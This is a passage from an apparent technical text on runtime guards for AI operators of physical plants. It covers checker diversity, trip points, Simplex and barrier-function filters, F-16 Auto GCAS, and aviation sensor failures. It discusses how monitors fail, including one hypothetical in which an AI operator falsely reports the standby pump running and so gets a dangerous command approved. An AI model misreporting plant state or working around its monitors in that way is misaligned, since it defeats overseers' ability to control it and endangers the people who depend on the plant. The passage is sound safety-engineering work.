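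If a stronger AI operator makes one wrong command every two days instead of one a day, but its checker's coverage falls from 68 to 17 per cent, the number of misses rises from 0.32 to about 0.42 a day. This is an extreme case, built from the two ends of one checker's range. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the answers of a smaller and a larger model on one group of mathematical problems, the larger model still led, though its lead shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. A better AI operator is usually still worth having, but a plant can't measure a checker's coverage with one AI operator and assume that it will hold for the next.

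Using a stronger checker only partly solves the problem. When the solutions came from strong models, or the problems were very hard, GPT-4o as a checker added little more than a small open model did. The models in this study are now old, and the best current ones would surely do better on these problems, but the AI operators they would check have also improved.

Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers are more likely to reject correct answers to hard problems. A checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so if its solution is wrong, it rejects a correct one. At the waterworks, false alarms would be most frequent in unusual conditions, such as the rainstorm when the right dose is four times the normal one.

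### Choosing a checker that fails differently

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for the ways in which several parts could fail together and then change the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. The same approach suits AI checkers. A waterworks could give two candidate checkers the same set of wrong commands and, for each candidate, count how many commands both it and the AI operator's self-check miss. In the invented example, both candidates have 50 per cent coverage, but one leaves 34 per cent of errors uncaught and the other 16 per cent, a difference that only this joint count shows.

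Giving the checker different instructions from the AI operator's may help it avoid the same errors. The operator uses the readings to choose a dose. The checker could instead consider that a reading might be wrong and look for conflicts with other evidence, such as the pump's recent output. The two tasks may be hard in different cases, though this would have to be measured.

Bishop sees more promise in diversity at the level of the whole plant, with systems that do different jobs in different ways. Programs written from one specification all inherit its errors, and a vote among them may achieve what Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification". AI systems that work from the same readings also inherit any errors in those readings, so with the dirty chlorine sensor, three models from three companies would probably do no better than three attempts by one model. A much simpler checker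 with its own sensor could raise an alarm, even if all it did was compare its reading with the amount of chlorine the water should contain.

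## Limits and backup controllers outside the AI

A simple device with its own sensor can intervene as well as raise an alarm. The float switch at the waterworks stops the filling pump when the water gets too high, whether the AI operator confused two units, relied on an old reading or sent a command to the wrong pump. The checks described so far examine commands, so each catches some kinds of error better than others. A limit on the plant itself works equally well against slips and mistakes, because either can flood the tank only by raising the water level. But engineers have to specify the dangerous conditions in advance, and there must be a safe action available when the plant approaches one.

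### Interlocks and shutdown systems

An *interlock* keeps two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift, whose doors can't open while it is moving and which can't move while its doors are open. At the waterworks, an interlock could keep a pump from starting unless the valve behind it is open. If the AI operator skipped a step, the interlock would stop it from starting the pump against a closed valve. This interlock needs only a switch on the valve, wired into the pump's starter, so it has no software that could contain errors.

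Each interlock covers only the combination that engineers built it for. A waterworks with 20 devices that can be on or off has 190 pairs of devices and more than a million possible settings. Engineers can't build an interlock for every setting, so they choose the combinations they know to be dangerous.

A separate shutdown system, such as the float switch, protects against more errors with fewer parts. It acts when a measurement reaches a set value, the *trip point*, whatever combination of commands caused this. Because a shutdown takes time, the trip point has to come before the limit.

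### Where to set the trip point

Suppose the waterworks also has a small balancing tank that overflows at 5.00 metres. With the pump at full speed, the level rises 2 centimetres a second. The sensor sends a reading every 5 seconds, so the latest reading may be up to 5 seconds old. The pump takes 10 seconds to stop, and to be safe the engineers assume it delivers its full flow for all 10.

The water can therefore rise for 5 seconds before the next reading shows it, and for another 10 seconds after the stop signal:

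2 × (5 + 10) = 30 centimetres.

The trip point has to be 30 centimetres below the limit, at 4.70 metres. If the sensor can also read 5 centimetres too low, the trip point drops to 4.65. In general,

trip point = limit − rate of rise × (age of reading + stopping time) − sensor error.

A trip point of 4.90 metres would let the floor flood. If the water were at 4.89 metres at one reading, the pump would keep running. The water would reach 4.99 metres by the next reading and 5.19 metres before the pump stopped.

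This calculation uses only numbers that describe the plant, not the AI. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property separation. If the safety argument depends only on the guard, engineers can retrain or replace the AI without redoing it. This matters because AI models change much faster than anyone can recertify a plant. The same paper argues that a common way of certifying such guards violates separation.

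A trip point can easily be set too high by accident. Suppose the balancing tank has two pumps, but the engineers measured a rise of 2 centimetres a second while the AI operator was using only one. After an update, the AI operator starts using both, and the level rises 4 centimetres a second. With a trip point of 4.65 metres, the water could now reach 5.30 metres. The correct trip point would be 4.35 metres, because the calculation has to use the fastest rise that any command could produce, including commands the AI operator has never sent.

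NASA engineers have applied much the same reasoning to drones. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues studied a drone that follows another under an untrusted controller. If the gap gets too small, a trusted controller takes over and brakes. The distance that triggers the switch allows for the time between readings and the time needed to slow down. The researchers used a theorem prover to show that the drones stay far enough apart whatever the untrusted controller does, provided it stays within a known range of speeds. In doing so, they also found a maximum time between readings, beyond which the proof fails.

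### One Simplex cycle

A shutdown system can only stop the plant. In the *Simplex* design, a form of runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a *backup controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that keeps the plant safe and may also keep it running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting a learned controller's authority rather than proving that the controller is right.

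Simplex relies on the difference between a state that is harmless now and a state from which the plant can still recover. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the backup controller, if it takes over now, can keep the plant within its limits for good. Let φ(x) ≥ 0 mean that state x is within the limits, and let x_b(t) be the state t seconds after the backup controller takes over at x. The recoverable region is then

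R = { x : φ(x_b(t)) ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 0 }.

For the balancing tank, x is the water level in metres and φ(x) = 5.00 − x. The backup controller stops the pump. Stopping from full speed lets the water rise by up to another 20 centimetres, so R contains every level up to 4.80 metres.

The monitor runs through the same steps every 5 seconds. Assume for simplicity that the sensor is exact.

1. It reads the state. The level is 4.66 metres.
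2. It predicts the result of the proposed command. The AI operator commands full speed, which will bring the level to 4.76 metres by the next reading.
3. It tests whether the backup controller could still recover from there. Stopping the pump at 4.76 would let the water reach 4.96, which is within the limit.
4. It passes the command to the pump.

Five seconds later, the level is 4.76 metres and the AI operator again commands full speed. The predicted level is 4.86, and stopping from there would let the water reach 5.06. The monitor therefore switches to the backup controller now, so the water peaks at 4.96. In general, the monitor sends command u if F(x, u), the state that u is predicted to produce from the current state x, is in R. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

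If the plant starts in R, it is still in R after every cycle. Either the predicted state was in R, or the backup controller took over, and by definition that controller can keep the plant in R. This proof holds however the AI operator arrived at u, as long as the prediction is right and the backup controller works.

At full speed, the rule gives the same 4.70 metres as the trip-point calculation, but it is more flexible than a fixed trip point because it uses the pump's current speed. If the pump is already at half speed at 4.76 metres, the level will be only 4.81 metres at the next reading, and stopping from half speed adds at most 10 centimetres, so the monitor can let the pump continue.

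The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returns control as soon as the level falls below 4.70 metres, an AI that is wrong about the tank will command full speed again, and control will pass back and forth every few seconds, which wears out the pump. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* designs, which keep the backup controller in charge until a further condition is met, such as a level below 4 metres or a reset by a person.

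### Filters that change a command slightly

Switching controllers is abrupt. A *safety filter* changes the AI operator's command only as much as safety requires, and leaves most commands alone.

The usual tool is a *barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In plain words, the plant may move towards the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets, and at the edge it may not move any further out. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter sends the one closest to the AI operator's, which means that it minimises (u − u_AI)².

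Suppose the balancing tank's pump has a variable speed. The engineers put the edge at 4.65 metres, to allow for delays and sensor error, so h = 4.65 − x. If the level rises at r metres a second, h falls at the same rate. With α(h) = 0.02h, the condition becomes

r ≤ 0.02 × (4.65 − x).

Below 3.65 metres, the filter allows full speed. At 4.15 metres, it limits the rise to 1 centimetre a second, which halves a command for full speed. At 4.65 metres, it allows no rise. The filter slows the pump gradually, but it starts a metre below the edge. With 0.05 instead of 0.02, it would start at 4.25 metres and slow the pump more sharply.

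The difficult part is finding a barrier function for which a permitted command always exists. For the tank this is easy, because the pump can always run more slowly. For a vehicle, h has to include speed and the strength of the brakes as well as the distance to the wall, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Hobbs and colleagues note that such functions become very hard to find for complicated systems, and that the ones engineers find often rule out many safe states.

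Simplex has the same problem with its recoverable region. Engineers can calculate a region in advance that holds in all circumstances, which makes it small, or the monitor can calculate one during operation from current conditions, which takes computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method does part of the calculation in advance and uses several backup controllers that can recover from different states. In the paper's trials on a curved path, the system kept a vehicle within the safety limit of 1.0 metre from its line.

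### The F-16's automatic recovery

A similar guard has been in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the AI operator. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. If that path comes too close to the terrain on its digital map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

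Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called to him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without detecting that the pilot was unconscious, which it had no means of doing.

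One rescue isn't enough to calculate what share of crashes the system prevents. That also requires knowing how often the system failed to act when an F-16 was headed for the ground. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98 per cent, which increased test pilots' trust. But they use "reliability" to mean consistent operation, which they distinguish from safety, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of crashes prevented.

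Auto GCAS's first requirement is to do no harm, its second is not to interfere with the pilot, and only its third is to prevent collisions. It therefore doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a part it depends on has failed. The designers chose this order because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, which is about 300 metres of flight at 400 knots.

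An AI operator's guard could step in earlier because false recoveries don't annoy the AI, though they might annoy the staff of a waterworks if the guard keeps stopping their pumps. The staff would also need a list of exceptions like the F-16's, and the guard gives no protection in any of the conditions on that list.

### A backup that nobody has proved safe

Classical Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, which may be impossible to write for a complicated plant. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by checking the backup controller's plans during operation. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds a series of further commands that should bring the plant to a permanently safe state. The monitor simulates the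 whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and sends the first command. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last sequence it stored. The plant therefore always has a checked sequence to follow, even if both controllers are faulty.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s, evenly spaced around a circle and flying towards its centre. The backup controller was a set of neural networks trained to imitate an existing collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, so it was bound to make errors with more than two. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

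| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three and with fifteen aircraft, the monitor prevented a collision or a near miss. With four, it also succeeded, although it let the aircraft come much closer together than the networks alone did. The networks had steered the aircraft far off their routes unnecessarily, while the monitor changed the routes only as much as needed to keep the required separation.

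The result of 1,500.5 feet depends heavily on the simulation. As in the experiments on simulated plants and grids, the same model checked the commands and simulated their effects. On a real aircraft, a gust of wind or a small sensor error would use up the remaining half foot, so the engineers would have to add a margin, as with the tank. Mehmood and colleagues did test a version with uncertain positions and disturbances on seven simulated robots, by calculating all the places each robot could reach instead of a single path. The calculation took only about 2 milliseconds, though the robots' motion is far simpler than an aircraft's.

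Checking fifteen aircraft takes longer. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one laptop simulating all fifteen in turn would run less than four times faster than real time. Checking a one-minute escape would then take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft needed a new decision every two seconds. The design would remain safe because the monitor would keep using stored sequences, but the main controller would rarely fly the aircraft.

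### Learned controllers behind a guard

In *RADICS* (2021), Wheatman, Chen and colleagues added a guard to a learned controller for traffic lights in a small simulated street grid. The guard switched to a safe controller, an ordinary timer, when the average speed fell below 4 metres a second. A second version also ran a short simulation of upcoming traffic so that it could switch sooner. The AI controller had trained on steady traffic of 500 vehicles an hour on each road into the grid. After a period of this traffic, the researchers cut the flow to 100 vehicles an hour on all roads but one for five minutes, then restored it.

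| Controller | Usual traffic | Unusual traffic | Usual traffic again | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| AI alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| AI with guard | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| AI with guard and look-ahead | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The figures are average speeds in metres a second. Cars moved 11 per cent faster under the AI than under the timer in traffic like the traffic the AI was trained on, but 42 per cent slower when most of the cars disappeared, which should have made the AI's job easier. Few people would have thought to test that case, but the guard still caught the failure because it monitored only the cars' speed.

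The guarded AI still did worse than the timer during the unusual traffic, because the guard acted only after things had gone wrong. The simpler guard also switched back to the AI too early, then switched again when the speed fell, despite a rule that it wait at least 60 seconds. Wheatman and colleagues call the test preliminary, but it shows that a guard's limit sets the worst outcome the guard will allow, and that an AI operator in an unfamiliar situation may well produce outcomes close to that limit.

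There is more evidence on guards that check a language model's proposals, such as the fixed rules in *OperAItor*, than on guards that take over from the model. In the benchmark *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an industrial action, and an independent program decides whether the action is admissible and records the first requirement it fails. The benchmark comes with a warning that it is for evaluation and has none of the guarantees of a certified protection system. The learned controller at PUR-1 ran under a real protection system, but that system had little need to intervene.

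### Guarding the AI or making it reliable

Developers have limited effort to divide between improving an AI operator and building simpler systems around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think the field favors the wrong one. As more of a system consists of AI, they write, its builders focus less on using AI safely and more on making the AI itself safe, by trying to train out its dangerous errors. They think this can't succeed because the errors are rare, individually different and enormous in number. They call on governments to require outside monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

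The best argument for a simple guard is that engineers can verify it. Nobody can inspect a language model and establish that it will never overfill a tank, but an engineer can establish this for a float switch or a hundred-line program that compares two numbers. A guard that is simple enough may contain no faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that this possibility supports very strong claims about the whole system.

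Suppose the AI operator sends a command that would break a limit once in 1,000 commands, and the engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that the guard is free of faults. A faultless guard stops every such command, so harm requires both a bad command and a faulty guard, with a probability of at most

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, which is the bound that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. Multiplying the two numbers was wrong for two AI systems, because both find the same cases hard. Here it is legitimate, because a guard's freedom from faults doesn't depend on which commands the AI operator sends. The 99.9 per cent is a degree of confidence, however, and not a measured rate. If the guard does have a fault, it may miss the same command every time. How engineers could earn that much confidence is a question of testing and proof.

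One reason to make the AI itself reliable is that most of what it does, good or bad, happens within the limits, where a guard doesn't intervene. Training can improve all of this behavior, as Luo and colleagues found with agents that learned to test their own work. Hobbs and colleagues advocate guards, but they also say that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller and can't replace it. Every guard also adds parts that can fail and need testing. There are also proposals for AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, though Bloomfield and Rushby consider them speculative.

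Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will themselves need AI to perceive their surroundings, so safety again depends partly on trusting AI, which they wanted to avoid. Guards for self-driving cars unavoidably need AI, although a level sensor does not. Which approach deserves more effort depends on the hazard and the plant.

### Hazards that no limit describes

A limit on the dosing pump can contain the error caused by the dirty chlorine sensor, which leads the AI operator to keep raising the dose. Suppose the engineers limit the pump to 5 litres an hour, which gives 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water at the normal flow. The limit still allows the doubled dose of 4 litres an hour, but when the AI operator tries to go to 6 or more, the pump stays at 5. The town gets two and a half times the usual chlorine, but the error stops growing, and the limit works without any evidence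 that the sensor is wrong.

For other hazards, there is no obvious number to set as a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss emergency braking as a guard for self-driving cars. Emergency braking deals with forward collisions, but a study of 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers sorted them into 37 categories. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services without hitting anything.

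Some hazards that seem beyond the reach of limits can be caught with a better limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most guards for vehicles check for collisions and road edges. Its own guard checks whether the vehicle could still finish its mission after a command, with all checkpoints within reach and enough of its budget left. A waterworks could apply the same idea to a command to drain a reservoir for cleaning the night before a hot day. The command breaks no limit on level or pressure, but the engineers could add a rule that the remaining water must cover the expected demand until the reservoir is full again.

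Limits may not catch errors of meaning, where a command is valid in form but still the wrong thing to do. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a check for such errors in the changes that AI agents make to cloud computing systems. Its guard enforces a fixed procedure for admitting changes, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic. So is the judgement of how much chlorine unusual water needs. For hazards like these, the reliability of the AI operator and of whatever reviews its commands matters more than any limit. Limits can't make a waterworks treat its water well, but they can cap the harm, so they are still the better first investment.

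### Plants without a safe fallback

In every design in this section, something safe eventually takes over. Wheatman and colleagues require that a safe, or at least acceptable, alternative exists. They also require that no single decision can cause total failure, because their guard monitors only the effects of decisions. A monitor that predicts a command's result before passing the command on can relax the second requirement, but not the first.

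For the balancing tank, the alternative is to stop the pump, but the town's supply can't stop for long. Mehmood and colleagues' aircraft can't stop at all, so the first stored sequence makes each one fly in circles indefinitely. A real aircraft could do this only until its fuel ran low. Many fallbacks are similarly temporary and give people some time to find something better.

Two guards can also require opposite actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One existing system handles the most critical danger first, so it avoids the ground and may cross the boundary. A waterworks could face a similar conflict if it set both a maximum chlorine dose and a minimum chlorine level at the tap. In the rainstorm, perhaps no dose would satisfy both limits. The engineers have to decide in advance which guard takes priority, because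 the guards themselves provide no basis for choosing.

One solution is to change the plant so that a fallback exists. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that a simple guard can protect it. A waterworks could store half a day's supply of treated water, so that dosing and pumping could safely stop for several hours. Where no such change is possible, a guard has nothing to switch to. Nobody can yet show that an AI operator is reliable enough to run such a plant without a fallback. This is a reason to leave direct control to people or conventional controllers and use the AI for advice.

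### What caution costs

A guard that acts early leaves some of the plant's capacity unused. The balancing tank loses its top 35 centimetres, or 7 per cent of its depth, to delays and sensor error. Taking a reading every second would recover 8 centimetres of that by raising the trip point from 4.65 to 4.73 metres. Better sensors and faster pumps often recover more performance than a more capable AI operator would.

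Shutdowns cost more, but conventional plants already bear some of that cost. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* stopped in most fault scenarios even without an AI operator.

The AI operator also has to adapt to its guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe but would set off the emergency brakes, so the car has to choose a worse one. An AI operator that ignores its guard will trigger it often, but taking the guard into account means staying further from the limits than necessary. Designers therefore can't develop the two entirely independently, even if the safety argument treats them separately.

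When a correct command exceeds the safety limit, as in the rainstorm, a filter that reduces the command to the limit does less damage than a guard that rejects it. If the limit is 5 litres an hour and the right dose is 8, a rejection leaves the pump at its usual 2, and the water keeps only 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A filter that cuts the command to 5 litres an hour leaves 0.5 milligrams per litre. Both methods block doses above 5 litres an hour.

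Performance can also be a reason to do without the AI. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a guard where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because that controller could run the plant by itself. In the traffic test, the AI was slower than the timer without a guard and about 5 per cent faster overall with the better guard. A city would have to decide whether that gain is worth a learned controller, a monitor, a simulator and the staff to maintain them, given that it needs to keep the timer anyway.

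## What a monitor can see: sensors and perception

A monitor outside the AI acts on measurements, so it protects the plant only as well as those measurements describe the plant. Even a faultless monitor at the balancing tank may let the floor flood if its level reading is half a metre too low. Engineers can write a monitor in separate code, run it on a separate computer and prove the code correct, but it may still get all its information from the AI operator or the AI's sensors.

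### Three kinds of dependence

The simplest case is a shared sensor. A monitor that reads the same dirty chlorine sensor as the AI operator will approve the doubled dose, no matter which company built the monitor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) accounts for shared mechanisms with a separate term in its formula for the failure rate of a monitored system.

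A monitor may also read the AI operator's summary of the plant's state. Suppose a rule forbids stopping the main pump unless the standby pump is running, and the AI operator falsely reports in its summary that the standby pump is running. A monitor that relies on the summary will apply the rule correctly, approve the command to stop the main pump, and leave the town without water. If the monitor instead read a flow meter on the standby pump, it would detect no flow and block the command.

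Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. The car's AI turns camera and radar data into a *model*, a representation of the road and everyone on it, and then chooses what to do. A guard can simulate each proposed action against the model and reject the dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that engineers can verify such a guard very thoroughly, but it will still miss any pedestrian who is not in the model. They think language models have no explicit model of the world that anyone could check, and so are worse in this respect.

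Finally, a monitor may need machine learning of its own to detect the hazard. For example, after a cleaning, the filling pump must not start while anyone is still inside the storage tank. A camera can watch the tank, but recognising a person in the picture requires a trained network, which can fail in much the same ways as the system it guards. For other hazards, a conventional instrument is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, no matter what kind of AI is flying it.

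### Angle-of-attack readings on two airliners

Three aircraft cases show how this goes wrong in practice. None involved AI, so they separate the problem of what a check can detect from the problem of how a neural network interprets it.

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings lose their lift. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigation found that one cause was a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor (Bellamy, 2019). A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle appeared too large, and Boeing had designed it to rely on a single sensor, according to the investigators' findings quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The sensor's false reading set MCAS off repeatedly.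 Five months later a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reports.

The crew was the check on a wrong MCAS command. Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The aircraft already had a better signal from a second angle-of-attack sensor on the other side of its nose. Since only one sensor was misaligned, their readings would have differed. MCAS could have responded to that difference by not moving the nose, whichever sensor was wrong.

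Redundant sensors do not always protect a control system from false data. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, describes a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. The Airbus A330 had three units supplying data, and while it cruised at 37,000 feet, one of them began to send *spikes*, brief false values. The other two worked normally throughout. Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

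The computers filtered out a spike by holding an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This works if the spike is over by then, but a second spike at the end of the 1.2 seconds could pass as a true reading. Littlewood and Rushby blame this algorithm, since revised, and conclude that the processing of sensor data can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are diverse. The healthy units' readings, which differed from the spike, would have exposed it. So would their acceleration measurements, because an airliner can't swing to a steep angle and back within a second without accelerations that those units would have measured.

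### Fuel in the wrong tanks

In the third case the readings were fine. On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London. Each of its four engines drew fuel from its own inner wing tank, and two computers, one in charge and one in reserve, kept these tanks topped up from the others. At 19:34, about three hours into the flight, the transfers stopped. Most likely, the computer in charge was still calculating correctly but had lost its connections to the valves and the warning system, so its results reached nobody (Barnett, 2007, *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*). The reserve computer should have taken over, but it had probably rated its own health as even worse.

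The table covers the tank that fed engine 1. The time of the backup signal is estimated from how fast the tank was emptying, about 2,000 kilograms an hour.

| Time | Fuel in the tank | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Transfer from the centre tank, or a warning that it had failed |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Transfer from the tail, or a warning |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Transfer from the outer wing tanks, or a warning |
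| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low-fuel warning |
| About 03:05 | 704 to 840 kg | Backup low-fuel warning |
| 03:28 | 0 kg | |

None of the warnings appeared. Engine 1 ran down within a minute of the tank emptying, and the pilots suspected a leak. Twelve minutes later, engine 4 began to fail. The pilots opened the valves that connect the tanks, engine 4 recovered, and they landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

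The backup warning came from a separate device built for this purpose. The aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and as far as it could detect, at least one of them was still working. Littlewood and Rushby plausibly suggest that the rule was meant to prevent false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data than the cruder device whenever they were working. But the rule also made the backup warning depend on the fuel computers, whose failures it was supposed to cover.

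The pilots couldn't easily have caught the fault either. They looked at the fuel display six times between 21:00 and 03:02, never for more than about 12 seconds, and the total was what it should have been. When engine 1 stopped, the aircraft still had about 27 tonnes of fuel. Barnett notes that nobody required the pilots to check how the fuel was distributed.

He recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning. Another recommendation, in the CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report*, was that the US regulator make sure low-fuel warnings on large aircraft are independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel. Either change would have given this crew more than 20 minutes' warning. Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring the distribution of fuel instead. At 19:41 the tank for engine 1 had fallen below the level at which it should be refilled, while 5,312 kilograms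 were unused in the centre tank. A program that compared the two could have raised the alarm nearly eight hours before the engine stopped. It would have needed no new sensor, since the flight recorder logged fuel quantities throughout the flight.

### Different measurements and conservation laws

A second chlorine sensor of the same make, in the same water, will probably get dirty at about the same rate as the first. Measuring a different physical quantity is a better safeguard, and the nuclear industry commonly gives its protection systems separate channels for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. At the waterworks, the amount of solution leaving the chlorine tank is a useful indicator of how much chlorine is in the water, and dirt in the main doesn't affect it.

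Different measurements become more useful when a law of physics connects them. Water that enters the storage tank either leaves it or raises the level. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 500 square metres, the filling pump delivers 550 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 300. The level should then rise by

(550 − 300) / 500 = 0.5 metres an hour.

Now the level sensor sticks at 3.1 metres. After t hours, the expected rise is 50t centimetres and the sensor shows none. Some mismatch is normal. If each level reading can be off by 5 centimetres, a difference between two readings can be off by 10, and if each flow meter can be off by 2 per cent, the calculated rise can be wrong by another 3.4 centimetres an hour. The sensor is certainly in conflict with the meters once

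50t > 10 + 3.4t,

which happens after about 13 minutes, when the water has risen 11 centimetres. If the pump delivers only 320 cubic metres an hour, the same test takes more than six and a half hours, and the water rises 26 centimetres in that time. So the test is slowest when the tank fills slowly, which is usually when there is least hurry, but the margin below the rim has to allow for the larger figure.

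Many plausibility tests are based on experience of what usually happens, not on physical law. On 12 May 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, stalled several times in succession. One of its monitors detected faults in a data connection by checking whether the data was physically plausible, and it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked exactly as its designers had specified.

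The Qantas computers accepted a false value and the monitor on Flight 903 rejected true ones, so a stricter or looser threshold can't be the general remedy. Unlike the roll limit, the water balance holds in extreme conditions as well as ordinary ones, provided that the meters cover every pipe. A burst pipe between the meters would still set off an alarm, but the staff would want to know about it.

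### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also test whether a learned system's current input resembles the data it was trained on. A network that has seen only clear water may give a confident but worthless answer about muddy water. In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a device that makes this check an environment guard.

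The simplest version measures distance from the average. Suppose the AI operator trained on data in which the flow averaged 300 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 50, and the water temperature averaged 12 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. The detector can score a new input as

s = ((flow − 300) / 50)² + ((temperature − 12) / 4)².

A flow of 400 at 20 degrees scores 8, because both values are two standard deviations from their means. The engineers set the alarm threshold by looking at the scores of ordinary data. If flow and temperature vary independently and each follows a bell curve, a share e^(−s/2) of ordinary inputs scores above s, so 1 in 100 scores above 9.2. With a reading every five minutes, a threshold of 9.2 gives about three false alarms a day. Raising it to 18.4 cuts this to about one a month, but then a flow of 450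 at 24 degrees, with both values three standard deviations from their means, scores 18 and raises no alarm.

This works for two numbers and badly for a camera image with millions of them. One alternative is to have the network learn its own confidence. It gives a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and during training it is graded on

cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the true answer. If the truth is 0.8 and the network predicts 0.4, a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.44, while a confidence of 0.2 gives 0.72 and a much better grade. A penalty for low confidence keeps the network from claiming ignorance every time. The network therefore learns to lower c where it tends to be wrong, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider the result an effective way to detect unfamiliar conditions. But c isn't a probability. Engineers have to find the right threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the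 model changes, so the guard loses the separation from the AI that made a trip point so convenient.

Another method tests many slightly altered copies of the input, concentrating the changes on the features that most influence the answer, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 97 of 100 altered pictures of the tank are still classified as "empty", the confidence is 0.97. This needs no access to the network's internals. But it measures only how stable an answer is, and a network can consistently give the same wrong answer about something it has never seen, so Bloomfield and colleagues want other guards alongside it. They mention a study that found more than 50 confidence measures just for judging distance from a pair of images, and the scores often can't be compared with one another.

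Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and flag some correct commands. In the rainstorm, the water is unlike anything in the training data, so the detector would stop the AI operator from quadrupling the dose, even though that is the right command. With the dirty sensor, the detector would let the wrong command through, because the reading of 0.4 milligrams per litre is familiar. The town's water gives that reading whenever organic matter uses up half the chlorine. The detector's alarms are still useful, since an AI is on average less reliable in conditions it hasn't met, but measuring how many wrong commands it catches requires testing it on wrong commands. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the tests of a confidence measure to need more varied data than the tests of the model itself.

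### Narrow conditions and simpler perception

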